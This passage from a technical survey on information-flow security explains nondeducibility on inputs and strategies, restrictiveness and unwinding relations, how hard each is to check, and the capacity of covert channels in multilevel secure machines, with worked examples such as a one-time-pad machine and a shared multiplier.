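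For example, suppose an engineer places a device, a *relay*, between the high user and the one-time-pad machine. In each round, the relay receives the pad bit $x$ from the machine and a message bit $z$ from the high user, and enters $x \oplus z$ into the machine. The relay has no connection to the low user, so on its own it can't reveal anything.

| | High inputs from outside | Low user sees | Nondeducibility on inputs |
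|---|---|---|---|
| Relay alone | $x$ and $z$ | Nothing | Passes |
| One-time-pad machine alone | $y$ | $x \oplus y$ | Passes |
| Relay and machine together | $z$ | $z$ | Fails |

This leak can happen without an accomplice. The engineer may have wanted the relay to encrypt the message before it reached the machine, but the relay and the machine use the same pad bit, so the two encryptions cancel out.

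For any fixed message, the relay implements the accomplice's strategy in hardware, because it selects each input based on the machine's latest output to it. Nondeducibility on inputs covers attached devices only if their behavior doesn't depend on what the machine sends them.

### Why the stronger definition survives connection

A relay cannot compromise a machine that satisfies nondeducibility on strategies. The relay and the high user together always follow some high strategy for the machine, and every high strategy allows the same low views.

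The outcome is less obvious when both machines have low outputs and each feeds the other. Cassez and colleagues report that nondeducibility on strategies survives composition here too, in models that divide inputs and outputs into separate lines. A short argument shows why for machines with a shared clock, assuming that both machines accept every input, no wire leads from a high output to a low input, and each output reaches the other machine one step later.

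For any machine that satisfies the definition and any possible low view $v$ of $n$ steps, we can define a game of $n$ rounds between the high user and an opponent. In each round, the high user enters something, and the opponent then decides what the high screen shows. The opponent wins if some run of the machine produces exactly this sequence of high inputs and outputs and gives the low user $v$.

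Both players see every move and the game has a fixed length, so one of them must have a winning plan. A winning plan for the high user would be a strategy that excludes $v$, and the definition allows no such strategy. The opponent therefore has the winning plan, which is a rule that picks each high output from what has already happened on the high side and keeps $v$ possible whatever the high user enters next.

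When two such machines are connected, any low view of the pair consists of $v_1$ on one machine and $v_2$ on the other. Suppose the high outputs of each machine follow its rule. The rules work for any high inputs, including those from the other machine or from a high user with an elaborate strategy. So the pair can produce $v_1$ and $v_2$ together under every high strategy, and the combined system satisfies the definition.

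The safe version of the one-time-pad machine shows the pad bit $x$ after the high user types $y$, so it has such a rule, which is to answer each input $y$ with $x = \ell \oplus y$, where $\ell$ is the bit wanted on the low screen. The original machine has no such rule because it must show $x$ before it receives $y$. Nondeducibility on inputs guarantees only that a suitable $x$ exists for each complete list of inputs, and the choice of $x$ may depend on later inputs. Attaching a relay makes those later inputs depend on $x$, so the guarantee no longer ensures that a suitable $x$ exists.

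According to Cassez and colleagues, however, connecting systems does not always preserve a stricter form of nondeducibility on compositions, defined in asynchronous process algebra. It does preserve still stricter forms.

### Unwinding relations

*Unwinding* makes a system easier to check by replacing a claim about whole runs with claims about single steps. As Barthe recounts, Goguen and Meseguer introduced the technique in a sequel to their paper on noninterference.

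Cassez and colleagues adapt it to machines with a shared clock. An *unwinding relation* $\sim$ links pairs of states that should look alike to the low user, now and in the future. It is symmetric, so $s \sim t$ implies $t \sim s$, and it meets three conditions:

1. The starting state is related to itself: $s_0 \sim s_0$.
2. If $s \sim t$, the low user observes the same thing in $s$ and $t$.
3. Suppose $s \sim t$. Take any high actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ and any low action $b$. If the machine can move from $s$ to $s'$ when the users do $a_1$ and $b$, then it can move from $t$ to some $t'$ with $s' \sim t'$ when they do $a_2$ and $b$.

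A machine satisfies *restrictiveness* if it has an unwinding relation. The name comes from a closely related condition that McCullough proposed to replace nondeducibility.

The third condition provides most of the security. The high action may differ between the two states, but the machine must still be able to reach states that look alike to the low user. Since $s$ and $t$ can be the same state, the condition also limits what the high user can do from a single state.

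#### A shared multiplier

Cassez and colleagues describe a processor that illustrates how to find such a relation. It runs a high program and a low program at the same time. Each program has its own unit for easy instructions, such as addition, but they share one unit for hard instructions, such as multiplication. A hard instruction waits in its program's queue until the shared unit takes it. Each program can read a flag that indicates whether its result is ready.

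In one design, the shared unit gives priority to the program it did not serve last, and the high program has priority at the start. Suppose the low program begins with a multiplication:

| High program's first instruction | Shared unit's work in the second cycle | Low program's flag after two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low multiplication | Ready |
| Hard | High multiplication | Not ready |

The low program learns what kind of instruction the high program issued, so the design fails even nondeducibility on inputs. An accomplice could send long messages quickly by doing this repeatedly.

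An alternative design uses a fixed timetable, which provides security but wastes some cycles. The shared unit serves the high queue in even cycles and the low queue in odd cycles, and stands idle if that cycle's queue is empty. An unwinding relation for this design relates two states whenever they agree on the low program's queue, its outputs and whether the cycle is even or odd. Only these and the low program's next instruction affect what happens to it next, so the third condition holds.

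### Restrictiveness implies nondeducibility on strategies

Suppose a machine has an unwinding relation. For any possible low view $v$ and any high strategy $\pi$, we need a run in which the high user follows $\pi$ and the low user has the view $v$.

Some run $r$ produces $v$, though the high user in $r$ may not have followed $\pi$. Write $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$ for its states. We can build a second run, with states $s'_0, s'_1, \ldots, s'_n$, one step at a time:

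1. Start at $s'_0 = s_0$. The first condition gives $s_0 \sim s'_0$.
2. Suppose the second run has reached $s'_i$, with $s_i \sim s'_i$ and the same low view so far as $r$. Look up the action $a$ that $\pi$ prescribes for the high view in the second run.
3. Let the low user do whatever they did next in $r$. By the third condition, the machine can move from $s'_i$ under $a$ and this low action to a state $s'_{i+1}$ with $s_{i+1} \sim s'_{i+1}$.
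4. By the second condition, the low user observes the same thing in both new states, so the low views still match. Return to step 2.

After $n$ steps, the second run follows $\pi$ and has the low view $v$. The proof uses no details of $\pi$ because an unwinding relation covers every high action at every step, however the high user picks them.

Restrictiveness therefore implies nondeducibility on strategies, which in turn implies nondeducibility on inputs. The one-time-pad machine satisfies nondeducibility on inputs but not on strategies. Cassez and colleagues prove that restrictiveness is strictly stronger than both.

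#### A coin tossed early or late

A machine that tosses one coin shows the difference between restrictiveness and nondeducibility on strategies. The machine tosses the coin immediately if the high user's first input is 1, and one step later if it is 0. The low screen shows 0 until the second step, and the result of the toss from then on.

The low user sees either all 0s or a 1 that never goes away. Both are possible whatever the high user does, so the machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies, but it has no unwinding relation. An input of 0 leaves the machine in an undecided state, from which either result can follow, while an input of 1 leaves it in a decided state, where the result is already fixed. The third condition requires the undecided state to be related to one of the decided states, but the low screen can show either result from the undecided state and only one from a decided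 state.

### How hard the two nondeducibility notions are to check

Cassez and colleagues measure how hard each definition is to check on a machine with finitely many states and a shared clock:

| Definition | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Nondeducibility on inputs | PSPACE-complete |
| Nondeducibility on strategies | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Restrictiveness | Polynomial time |

*PSPACE* is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and *EXPSPACE* allows memory that grows exponentially. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. *Polynomial time* is the usual standard for a practical algorithm.

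#### Inputs

To prove that a machine violates nondeducibility on inputs, a checker must find a possible low view and a list of high inputs that never occur in the same run. It can build both step by step. At each step it tracks one state from a run that produces the low view, and the set of all states the machine could be in if the high user had instead entered the list and the low view were the same. If this set becomes empty, a low user with that view can rule out the list, which is a leak.

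A machine with $|S|$ states has at most $|S| \times 2^{|S|}$ combinations of a state and a set. The search may take a very long time, but it stores only one combination at a time, so polynomial memory is enough.

Cassez and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as deciding whether a nondeterministic automaton accepts every string, a standard PSPACE-complete problem. They turn the automaton into a machine where the high user has two possible first actions. One starts a simulation of the automaton, and the other starts a component that can produce every low view. The low user can sometimes tell which action the high user took if and only if the automaton rejects some string.

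#### Strategies

For nondeducibility on strategies, the checker must search for a high user's strategy that prevents some low view from occurring. The high user knows only part of the machine's state, and the strategy may react to each new observation, so the checker has to consider everything the high user might come to believe about it.

The one-time-pad machine with a clock illustrates the difference. The high user sees 0 in state $s_1$ and 1 in state $s_2$, and the next high input then determines the low bit. Suppose the checker wants to prevent a 1 from appearing on the low screen:

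| Kind of high plan | Possible states after the first step | Next input | Can the low screen still show 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | $\{s_1, s_2\}$ | 0 | Yes, from $s_2$ |
| Fixed list | $\{s_1, s_2\}$ | 1 | Yes, from $s_1$ |
| Strategy, after seeing 0 | $\{s_1\}$ | 0 | No |
| Strategy, after seeing 1 | $\{s_2\}$ | 1 | No |

The checker needs only one set of states for a fixed list of inputs, because the list must use the same input in both $s_1$ and $s_2$. A strategy can use different inputs in the two states, so the checker has to keep two sets and empty both.

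In a larger machine, the number of sets can grow enormously. Cassez and colleagues reduce the search by proving that a strategy need not depend on the whole high view. If any strategy excludes a low view, then so does one that uses only the time and the set of states the high user considers possible, assuming that what the low user has seen so far matches that view. But the checker must still track a collection of sets of states. For a machine with 100 states, it can record one set in 100 bits, one for each state. Recording an arbitrary collection of sets with one bit for each possible set would take $2^{100}$ bits, or about $10^{30}$.

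Every algorithm for this check needs exponential memory on some machines, because the problem is EXPSPACE-complete and computer scientists have proved that exponential memory solves problems that polynomial memory cannot. The corresponding result for inputs is weaker, because nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, although none is known.

#### A game with hidden plates

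To prove that the problem is this hard, Cassez and colleagues encode a game called BLIND-PEEK, which John Reif studied in 1984. Two players sit on opposite sides of a box that contains a stack of plates with holes in them. On each turn, a player slides one of their own plates in or out, or passes. A player wins if, after their own move, one of their holes in the lid lines up with holes in every plate. Player 1 can't see player 2's plates, so a plan for player 1 is just a list of moves. Deciding whether some list always wins is EXPSPACE-complete.

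With $n$ plates, the game has $2^n$ positions, far too many for the machine to have a separate state for each. Instead, the machine picks one plate at random and tracks only that plate. Neither user learns which plate it picked. The low user enters player 1's moves, the machine makes player 2's moves at random, and the high user watches both. Occasionally, the high user makes a claim about the game, such as that a particular hole is open all the way down.

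A false claim fails at one or more plates. In a run where the machine is tracking such a plate, it enters an error state from which every low observation remains possible. But if the high user claims a win for player 1 and the claim is true at every plate, one low observation can no longer occur. The high user therefore has a strategy that excludes a low view exactly when player 1 has a winning list of moves.

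The full position of the game exists only as the set of states that the high user considers possible, and appears nowhere in the machine. To follow the high user's reasoning, a checker has to reconstruct such sets.

#### Other kinds of system

Without a clock, the two nondeducibility notions are equivalent in the usual models, so neither is harder to check than the other. Cassez and colleagues report that checking either one is PSPACE-complete for asynchronous finite machines, and that the asynchronous version of restrictiveness can be checked in polynomial time.

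Automatic checking may be impossible for systems other than finite machines with discrete clocks. They cite proofs that no algorithm can check information flow for asynchronous systems with an unbounded stack, or even basic noninterference for systems whose clocks measure continuous time.

These results all concern one high user and one low user. For policies with many grades, Ryan's method divides the users once for each grade, with everyone cleared for at least that grade on the high side. *On Reductions from Multi-Domain Noninterference to the Two-Level Case* shows that this misses some leaks for nondeducibility on inputs in asynchronous systems. Suppose two departments each have their own confidential and secret grades. None of the method's divisions puts the secret users of both departments on one side and the confidential users of both on the other, although the confidential users might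 pool what they know. Catching every such leak requires checking every division of the users in which no information may pass from the high group to the low group.

### Checking restrictiveness

The polynomial-time algorithm for restrictiveness uses *partition refinement*. It first groups states that look the same to the low user, then splits any group whose states turn out not to belong together. States that are still in the same group at the end are related.

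Before it starts, the algorithm discards states that the machine can never reach. It then groups the remaining states by what the low user observes in them and repeats two checks:

1. For each state and each low action, it lists the groups the machine can move to next. If this list depends on the high action, the machine has no unwinding relation, and the algorithm stops.
2. If two states in the same group have different lists for some low action, it splits the group and starts again.

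If neither check finds a problem, the current grouping is the largest unwinding relation.

We can try this on the machine that tosses a coin early or late. It needs only six states, and the low user has only one action:

| State | Low user sees | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | Undecided if the high input is 0; tails or heads if it is 1 |
| Undecided | 0 | Zeros or ones |
| Tails | 0 | Zeros |
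| Heads | 0 | Ones |
| Zeros | 0 | Zeros |
| Ones | 1 | Ones |

At first there are two groups, because the low user sees 1 only in the state "ones". In the start state, both high inputs lead to the group that shows 0, so the first check finds nothing. The second check does find something: "undecided" can lead to either group, "heads" leads only to the group that shows 1, and the rest lead only to the group that shows 0. The algorithm splits the large group and now has four:

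$$\{\text{start, tails, zeros}\}, \quad \{\text{undecided}\}, \quad \{\text{heads}\}, \quad \{\text{ones}\}.$$

On the second pass, the start state fails the first check. An input of 0 leads to the group that contains "undecided", while an input of 1 leads to the groups that contain "tails" and "heads". The algorithm stops and reports that no unwinding relation exists.

Suppose the machine instead always waits until the second step to toss the coin, so that both inputs lead to "undecided". It then no longer uses the states "tails" and "heads", but the low user sees exactly the same things as before. The algorithm separates "undecided" from "start" and "zeros" on the first pass, and "start" from "zeros" on the second. Every state is then in its own group, and no list depends on the high input, so the machine now satisfies restrictiveness.

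Each split increases the number of groups, so there can be at most as many passes as states. Cassez and colleagues bound the total running time by a constant times

$$|A_H|^2 \times |A_L| \times |S|^3,$$

where $A_H$ and $A_L$ are the sets of high and low actions. Doubling the number of states multiplies this bound by eight.

Even so, a polynomial in the number of states can be very large. A device with only 40 bits of memory can have $2^{40}$ states, or about a trillion. For such systems, people usually describe the unwinding relation by a rule, as with the processor's timetable, and have a proof assistant check the argument. Barthe lists two systems whose developers proved confidentiality this way, a conference management system and a social platform. Both proofs use *bounded deducibility*, a framework that combines unwinding with a form of nondeducibility and allows the system to release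 specified information.

### Checking the text of a program

Programs that handle whole numbers of any size have infinitely many states, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it is secure. O'Neill and colleagues trace this to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes. Any program without inputs or outputs can be given two extra lines at the end, one that reads a number from the high channel H and one that writes it to the low channel L. The new program leaks if and only if the original finishes, so an algorithm that always decided correctly whether a program leaks could also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

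A checker can still be useful if it never approves an insecure program, even though it rejects some secure ones. O'Neill and colleagues use a *type system*, a set of rules that a compiler can apply to the text of a program without running it. It labels every variable high or low, and an expression is high if it contains a high variable. The main rules are:

- A program may store a high expression, or anything it reads from H, only in a high variable.
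- It may write only low expressions to L.
- If it tests a high expression, neither branch may change a low variable, use L or contain a loop.
- The condition of a loop must be low.

The rule about loops excludes programs like the one that loops forever if the high user enters 0 and otherwise writes 1 to L. Programmers don't have to supply the labels, because the checker can work them out.

O'Neill and colleagues prove that any program that follows the rules satisfies their strategy-based conditions, including the probabilistic one. This holds even though the rules don't involve strategies or probabilities and come from a system that Volpano, Smith and Irvine designed for programs that take all their inputs at the start. Under the rules, nothing from the high side can affect a low variable or the low channel, so it makes no difference how the high user chose the inputs.

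This also explains why the checker is so strict. The one-time-pad program reads $y$ from H, so $y$ is high, and so is $x \oplus y$. The program then writes $x \oplus y$ to L, which the rules forbid. This program leaks, so it should be rejected, but the rules also reject the safe version, in which the high user never sees $x$, because they don't account for the fact that a random bit can hide a secret. They also reject a program that writes $y - y$ to L, although the result is always 0.

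### Logics for knowledge and strategies

A more flexible approach is to write the security requirement in a formal logic and use a general algorithm to check it. In *Synthesis of Distributed Systems from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, van der Meyden and Wilke (2005) do this for a property close to nondeducibility on strategies. Let $p$ be a secret fact that the high user can see and that nobody's actions can change. They ask whether the high and low users can agree on rules of behaviour that make the following formula true in every run:

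$$F(K_L\, p \lor K_L \lnot p).$$

$F$ means "eventually" and $K_L$ means "the low user knows that", so the formula requires the low user to find out sooner or later whether $p$ is true. If such rules exist, the two users can reliably pass the secret. Van der Meyden and Wilke prove that an algorithm can decide whether such rules exist whenever the high user sees at least as much as the low user.

Their property detects fewer leaks than nondeducibility on strategies because it requires the accomplice to succeed in every run. Suppose a machine tosses a coin once at the start. If it lands heads, the low screen shows "open" and then everything the high user types. If it lands tails, the screen shows "closed" forever. An accomplice can pass on a secret only half the time, so the property detects no leak. But the machine violates nondeducibility on strategies, because a low user who sees "open"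 and then 1 can rule out the strategy of always entering 0.

The formula above requires the low user to know something. For formulas that can also require a user not to know something, van der Meyden and Wilke prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether suitable rules of behaviour exist. This holds even with two users, one who sees everything and one who sees nothing.

More recent work treats secrecy as a *hyperproperty*, a property of a whole set of runs. Noninterference in a deterministic system is a simple case, because two runs are enough to prove a violation. Nondeducibility is harder because it requires certain runs to exist, and observing a nondeterministic system for longer can show that a run exists but can never rule it out. Barthe finds relatively few machine-checked formalizations of hyperproperties, despite their importance in security. One of them, an algebra called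 BiKAT, deals with requirements of the form "for every run of one kind, there exists a run of another kind", which is also the form of nondeducibility on inputs. Nondeducibility on strategies must also cover every strategy, and the logic that Beutner and Finkbeiner proposed in 2021 is designed to express such requirements.

### Is the stricter condition a good substitute?

Cassez and colleagues recommend checking restrictiveness even when the goal is nondeducibility on strategies. Restrictiveness is much easier to check, and every machine that passes also satisfies nondeducibility on strategies, the weaker definition. But some machines fail even though no accomplice could use them, as in the example of the coin tossed early or late.

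O'Neill and colleagues describe a program with the same structure. It reads $x$ from H, writes 0 to L and then writes either 1 or 2 to L. If $x$ is 0, it chooses between 1 and 2 after writing the 0; otherwise it chooses before writing the 0. The program satisfies their conditions, but step-by-step conditions similar to restrictiveness reject it. O'Neill and colleagues object that such conditions implicitly assume that users can observe a program's internal choices. The criticism seems fair here, because a low user who sees only the outputs cannot tell when the program made its choice.

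In other cases, the rejection points to a real weakness. Suppose a machine secretly tosses a coin when it starts. If the coin lands heads, the machine copies every high input to the low screen. If it lands tails, the machine shows random bits. Any string on the low screen could be random bits, so the machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies, even though half the time it displays every secret in plain text. Restrictiveness rejects the machine because, once the coin has landed heads, the low output depends on the high input.

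Restrictiveness catches this because it applies to every state the machine can reach, not only the starting state. Cassez and colleagues call a definition *persistent* if a secure system stays secure when restarted from any reachable state, and note that neither nondeducibility notion has this property. Persistence matters if information about the machine's past might get out, because a system that meets a persistent definition would still protect later secrets even if every earlier one became public.

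Whether the safe version of the one-time-pad machine satisfies restrictiveness depends on when it draws the pad bit $x$. Suppose the machine draws $x$, stores it, takes $y$ from the high user and then shows $x \oplus y$ to the low user. Restrictiveness rejects this design because, when the stored bit is 0, the low screen will show exactly what the high user enters. If the machine draws $x$ only after it has received $y$, it passes. Users would notice no difference between the two designs, but in the first an accomplice could steal the stored bit.

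An engineer can often respond to a rejection by moving a random choice to a later point, which repairs both the pad machine and the coin machine. When the algorithm rejects a machine, it helps by identifying a state in which two high actions have different effects. If the design can't be changed, the engineer can next test nondeducibility on inputs, because a machine that fails it also fails the version for strategies. Only a machine that passes this test but fails restrictiveness needs the computationally demanding search for a strategy. Cassez and colleagues leave open how many practical systems are of this kind.

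## How many bits can be sent

Under the definitions so far, a system either passes or fails. A system that leaks one bit a year and one that copies every secret file to the low screen both fail nondeducibility on strategies. To distinguish them, we need to measure how fast each one leaks, which we can do with information theory. Wittbold and Johnson used it in their 1990 paper to examine nondeducibility.

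### Capacity

A *channel* takes an input $X$ from a sender and gives an output $Y$ to a receiver. Noise may change the signal on the way. Capacity is the most information, on average, that one use of the channel can carry, and Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, build up its definition from *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 P(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. $H(p)$ denotes the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$.

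The *conditional entropy* $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about the input that remains once the receiver has seen the output. The difference is the *mutual information*, the amount that gets through:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

The sender can't control the noise but can choose how often to send each input. *Capacity* is the largest mutual information that any such choice achieves. Claude Shannon, who founded the theory in the 1940s, proved that codes can make errors as rare as you like at any rate below capacity, but not at any rate above it.

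### Treating a machine as a channel

Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) applied this theory to machines of the kind Goguen and Meseguer had studied. A high user may type many inputs, or none, between two low outputs. Millen therefore took the channel's input to be the sequence of high inputs since the last low output, and treated the other users' inputs in that time as part of the noise. He proved that noninterference implies zero information flow if the high inputs are independent of the other users' inputs.

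The converse is false. In Millen's example, a machine holds one bit, any of three users can flip it, and the low user sees it. If the other users flip it an even number of times with probability $q$, the capacity from the high user to the low user is

$$C = 1 - H(q).$$

The amount of information that can be sent is 1 bit if the others never flip the bit, and 0 if the number of times they flip it is equally likely to be odd or even. The machine violates noninterference in both cases. It satisfies Sutherland's definition if the low view contains only the bit and the number of the others' flips can be odd or even. It fails if the low view also includes everyone else's flips. Millen calls the first choice of view optimistic and the second pessimistic.

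The same formula applies to the stream cipher in Purdue University's notes, where each key bit is 0 with 99 per cent probability. The cipher satisfies nondeducibility, but its capacity is $1 - H(0.01)$, or about 0.92 bits per message bit.

### The one-time-pad machine with and without sight of the pad

Suppose the one-time-pad machine chooses its bit $x$ by a fair coin flip, and the high user must enter $y$ without seeing $x$. The low output $x \oplus y$ is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever $y$ is. Its entropy is 1 bit whether or not $y$ is known, so the capacity is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits per round.

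If the high user sees $x$ first, an accomplice can make the low output equal to any secret bit $z$. If $z$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the low user starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about $z$ and ends with none. The capacity is 1 bit per round, the most a two-valued output can carry.

Millen's theorem assumed that the high inputs are independent of the noise. Here the noise is the pad bit, and an accomplice who can see it chooses inputs that depend on it.

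Now add a faulty wire that flips each low output with probability $p$, and suppose nobody can predict the flips. The accomplice can still cancel the pad but not the fault, so the capacity is $1 - H(p)$:

| Chance of a flip, $p$ | Capacity in bits per round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

At $p = 0.11$, about one bit in nine arrives wrong. The accomplice could send every bit three times and let the low user take the majority, which reduces errors to about one in thirty but takes three rounds per bit. Shannon's theorem implies that a better code exists for long messages. It can send a million bits in a little over two million rounds, with almost no chance of any error.

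This noisy machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies for the same reason as the system with the cosmic ray. With 1,000 words and a 1 per cent chance of a ray, that system has a capacity of about 9.8 bits per word, out of a possible 9.97. In *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, Gray and Syverson (1998) give such leaks, which even restrictiveness allows, as the main motivation for reasoning about probabilities.

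### Why seeing the pad is not feedback

The jump from 0 to 1 seems to contradict another of Shannon's theorems. A channel is *memoryless* if the noise in each use is independent of what happened before, and a sender has *feedback* if they learn what the receiver got from earlier transmissions. Shannon showed that feedback does not increase the capacity of a memoryless channel, as *The Feedback Capacity of Noisy Output is the STate (NOST) Channels* (2021) recounts. The theorem seems to apply here because the pad machine draws a fresh bit in every round and the high user gains only a view of a screen.

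The timing of the screen's display matters. The pad bit is the *state* of the channel in the current round and determines what the next input will do, whereas feedback is information about how past transmissions turned out. Shannon treated this situation separately in a 1958 paper, and Sigurjónsson and Kim extend his work to several users in *On Multiple User Channels with Causal State Information at the Transmitters*.

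His solution was to replace the channel's inputs with strategies. Let $U$ be a rule that gives an input for each possible state. The sender picks a rule, looks at the state and enters what the rule prescribes. This makes an ordinary channel from $U$ to $Y$, with capacity

$$C = \max_{P(u)} I(U;Y).$$

The list of rules must include every function from states to inputs. But if the states are independent from round to round, the rules can ignore past states without loss, as *Channel Code Design with Causal Side Information at the Encoder* (2007) explains. Information theorists call such rules *Shannon strategies*.

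In each round of the pad machine, the high user has four strategies: enter 0, enter 1, copy the pad bit, or enter its opposite. A sender who can't see the pad can use only the first two. Under either of these, the low user sees 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the choice between them carries no information. Copying the pad bit and entering its opposite always give different outputs, so a sender who can see the pad can use them to send one bit per round without error.

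*State-Dependent DMC with a Causal Helper* (2023) restates the result that knowing only past states does not raise capacity. So if the machine shows $x$ after the high user has entered $y$, the capacity is 0, which agrees with the result from nondeducibility on strategies.

Another way to resolve the puzzle is to model the channel as having memory inside blocks of two steps, as *Information Networks with in-Block Memory* (2012) does for channels of this type. In the pad machine, the high user sees $x$ in the first step, and the effect of the input in the second step depends on $x$. On this reading the pad bit is feedback, but Shannon's theorem doesn't apply because the channel has memory.

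The theorem also has an exception when no errors are acceptable. The *zero-error capacity* is the highest rate at which messages always arrive correctly, and feedback can raise it even on a memoryless channel, as *The Zero-Error Feedback Capacity of State-Dependent Channels* (2016) notes. Like nondeducibility, it depends only on which outputs are possible. Any machine that satisfies nondeducibility on strategies has a zero-error capacity of 0, because every low view fits every strategy, so the low user can never be sure which message the accomplice sent. The pad machine with the faulty wire satisfies nondeducibility on strategies but still carries half a bit per round.

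### Controlled signalling systems

In the pad machine, the low user only watches. Often, though, the receiving program must also act, for example by requesting a file, and its requests change the machine's state. Wittbold modeled this case in *Controlled Signalling Systems and Covert Channels* (1989), a year before the paper with Johnson.

A *controlled signalling system* is a deterministic machine with finitely many states and two cooperating programs, a high transmitter and a low receiver, which take turns. On each turn a program enters something, the machine changes state, and that program alone gets an output. The receiver follows a policy, which fixes its next input from its own earlier inputs and outputs. For a given policy, count the different strings of inputs and outputs that the receiver could have after $n$ turns. If there are $N_n$ of them, the long-run rate is the limiting value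 of

$$\frac{\log_2 N_n}{n}$$

as $n$ grows (technically, its upper limit). The capacity of the system is the highest rate over all policies.

Trying every policy would be hopeless, but Wittbold found a way to build the best one step by step. Let $s$ be the set of states the machine might be in, given what the receiver has seen, and let $V_n(s)$ be the largest number of different continuations that any policy can produce in $n$ more turns. Then

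$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_r \sum_t \mu(r; s, t)\, V_n(t),$$

where $\mu(r; s, t)$ is the number of outputs that would change the set from $s$ to $t$ after the receiver enters $r$. The receiver picks the input whose possible answers leave the most room for different messages later. Starting from $V_0 = 1$, repeated use of the equation gives the counts needed for the capacity.

#### Two systems that carry more together

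In *The Serial Product of Controlled Signalling Systems*, a report for the research organisation MITRE, Trostle (1991) studied the case where the programs have two such systems. On each turn, a program may use only one of them. Neither system feeds its output into the other, despite the name "serial product". Since the number of turns stays the same, one might expect the pair to have the capacity of the better system.

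Trostle gives a counterexample with nine states. The transmitter encodes two bits by choosing one of four states, and the receiver needs two turns to read them. The transmitter can do nothing useful during the second turn. It must then use a third turn to reset the system, while the receiver gets an answer that carries no information. The system sends two bits in three turns when used this way, and Trostle proves that its capacity is below 1 bit per turn under any policy.

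With two copies, A and B, each program can work on one copy while the other would be wasting its time:

| Turn | Transmitter | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts two bits into A | Reads the first bit from A |
| 2 | Puts two bits into B | Reads the second bit from A |
| 3 | Resets A | Reads the first bit from B |
| 4 | Puts two new bits into A | Reads the second bit from B |
| 5 | Resets B | Reads the first new bit from A |

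The receiver now gets a bit on every turn. Trostle's codes send $4n$ bits in $4n + 1$ turns, using the last turn to return both copies to their starting states. The pair therefore has a capacity of at least 1 bit per turn, which neither copy can reach alone.

An analyst who measures each part of a computer separately may thus underestimate the capacity of the whole. Trostle also found a class of systems for which the simple expectation is correct. In these, the transmitter can always leave the state unchanged and can reach in one move any state it could reach in two, so it never needs intermediate moves.

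### How leakage grows with running time

Lowe (2004) defined the capacity of covert channels by counting how many of a high user's behaviours a low user can tell apart, a definition close to nondeducibility on strategies. In *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), Mestel asked how such a count grows with time when both users can react to what they see.

Mestel measures leakage by how much the low user's chance of guessing the secret increases: a system leaks $k$ bits of *min-entropy* if the chance rises by a factor of $2^k$. He prefers this measure to mutual information, which is an average and can hide a serious risk. Suppose a system reveals a 512-bit key one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. The chance of guessing the key rises from $2^{-512}$ to about $1/8$, so the min-entropy leakage is about 509 bits. The mutual information is only 64 bits, which makes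 it seem that 448 bits of protection remain.

A user's strategy might involve tossing coins, so there are infinitely many strategies, but Mestel proves that it is enough to consider deterministic ones. Someone with a random strategy could toss all the coins before the run, which amounts to choosing a deterministic strategy at random. If the low user does this, remembering the results can only help, and the average over the choices can't be better than the best of them. For the high user, no random strategy makes a given low output more likely than the best deterministic one does, and the maximum leakage depends only on these highest probabilities.

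For a deterministic system, the maximum leakage is then the logarithm of the number of different views that can occur under the low user's best strategy. Mestel's main theorem is that for finite-state systems with a shared clock, the maximum leakage after $n$ steps is either proportional to $n$ or close to $k \log_2 n$ for some whole number $k$. If $k = 0$, the leakage never exceeds some fixed limit. Growth in between, such as $\sqrt{n}$, can't happen. An algorithm can tell the two cases apart, and find $k$, in polynomial time.

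A system that relays messages from the high user leaks $n$ bits in $n$ steps. Mestel contrasts it with a scheduler for a shared resource. The low user has priority at first. The high user can take over once and keep the resource until they first pause in using it, after which it belongs to the low user permanently. The high user can convey information only by choosing when to start and when to stop. In 1,000 steps there are about half a million such choices, which gives about 19 bits. Doubling the time to 2,000 steps adds only 2 more bits.

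Mestel regards linear growth as dangerous and logarithmic growth as roughly safe. His theorem extends to nondeterministic systems if the high user controls the system's choices, but this assumption is too pessimistic for the pad machine. A high user who controlled the pad could send a bit in every round even without being able to react to it, so the safe version would look as bad as the original. Mestel leaves the growth of leakage in probabilistic systems as an open problem.

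### Slow channels and short secrets

A rate lets designers weigh a leak against the cost of reducing it. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which a low user's update succeeds only if every higher user votes for it. An accomplice can send a 1 by voting against and a 0 by voting in favour. The system could disguise these signals by making the other users vote against at random, but honest updates would then fail more often. With 13 other users, their formulas give:

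| Chance that each user votes against | Capacity in bits per attempt | Average attempts per honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 211 |

The average wait applies when no accomplice is present and all 15 users, including the one who asked for the update, vote against it with the same probability.

Deciding what rate is low enough is harder. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls that the Orange Book, the US government's guide to evaluating secure computers, suggested treating 100 bits per second as high because many terminals ran at that speed. But he points out that even at one bit per second, a 512-bit encryption key would leak in under nine minutes.

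Even a capacity of zero is no guarantee, because capacity describes the long run. Moskowitz and Kang imagine a noiseless channel on which the first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the next takes 2, the next takes 4, and so on. Sending $n$ bits takes $2^n - 1$ ticks, so the long-run rate is

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{n}{2^n - 1} = 0.$$

One channel has zero capacity, yet its first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. Another sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, although it could deliver a short password almost at once.

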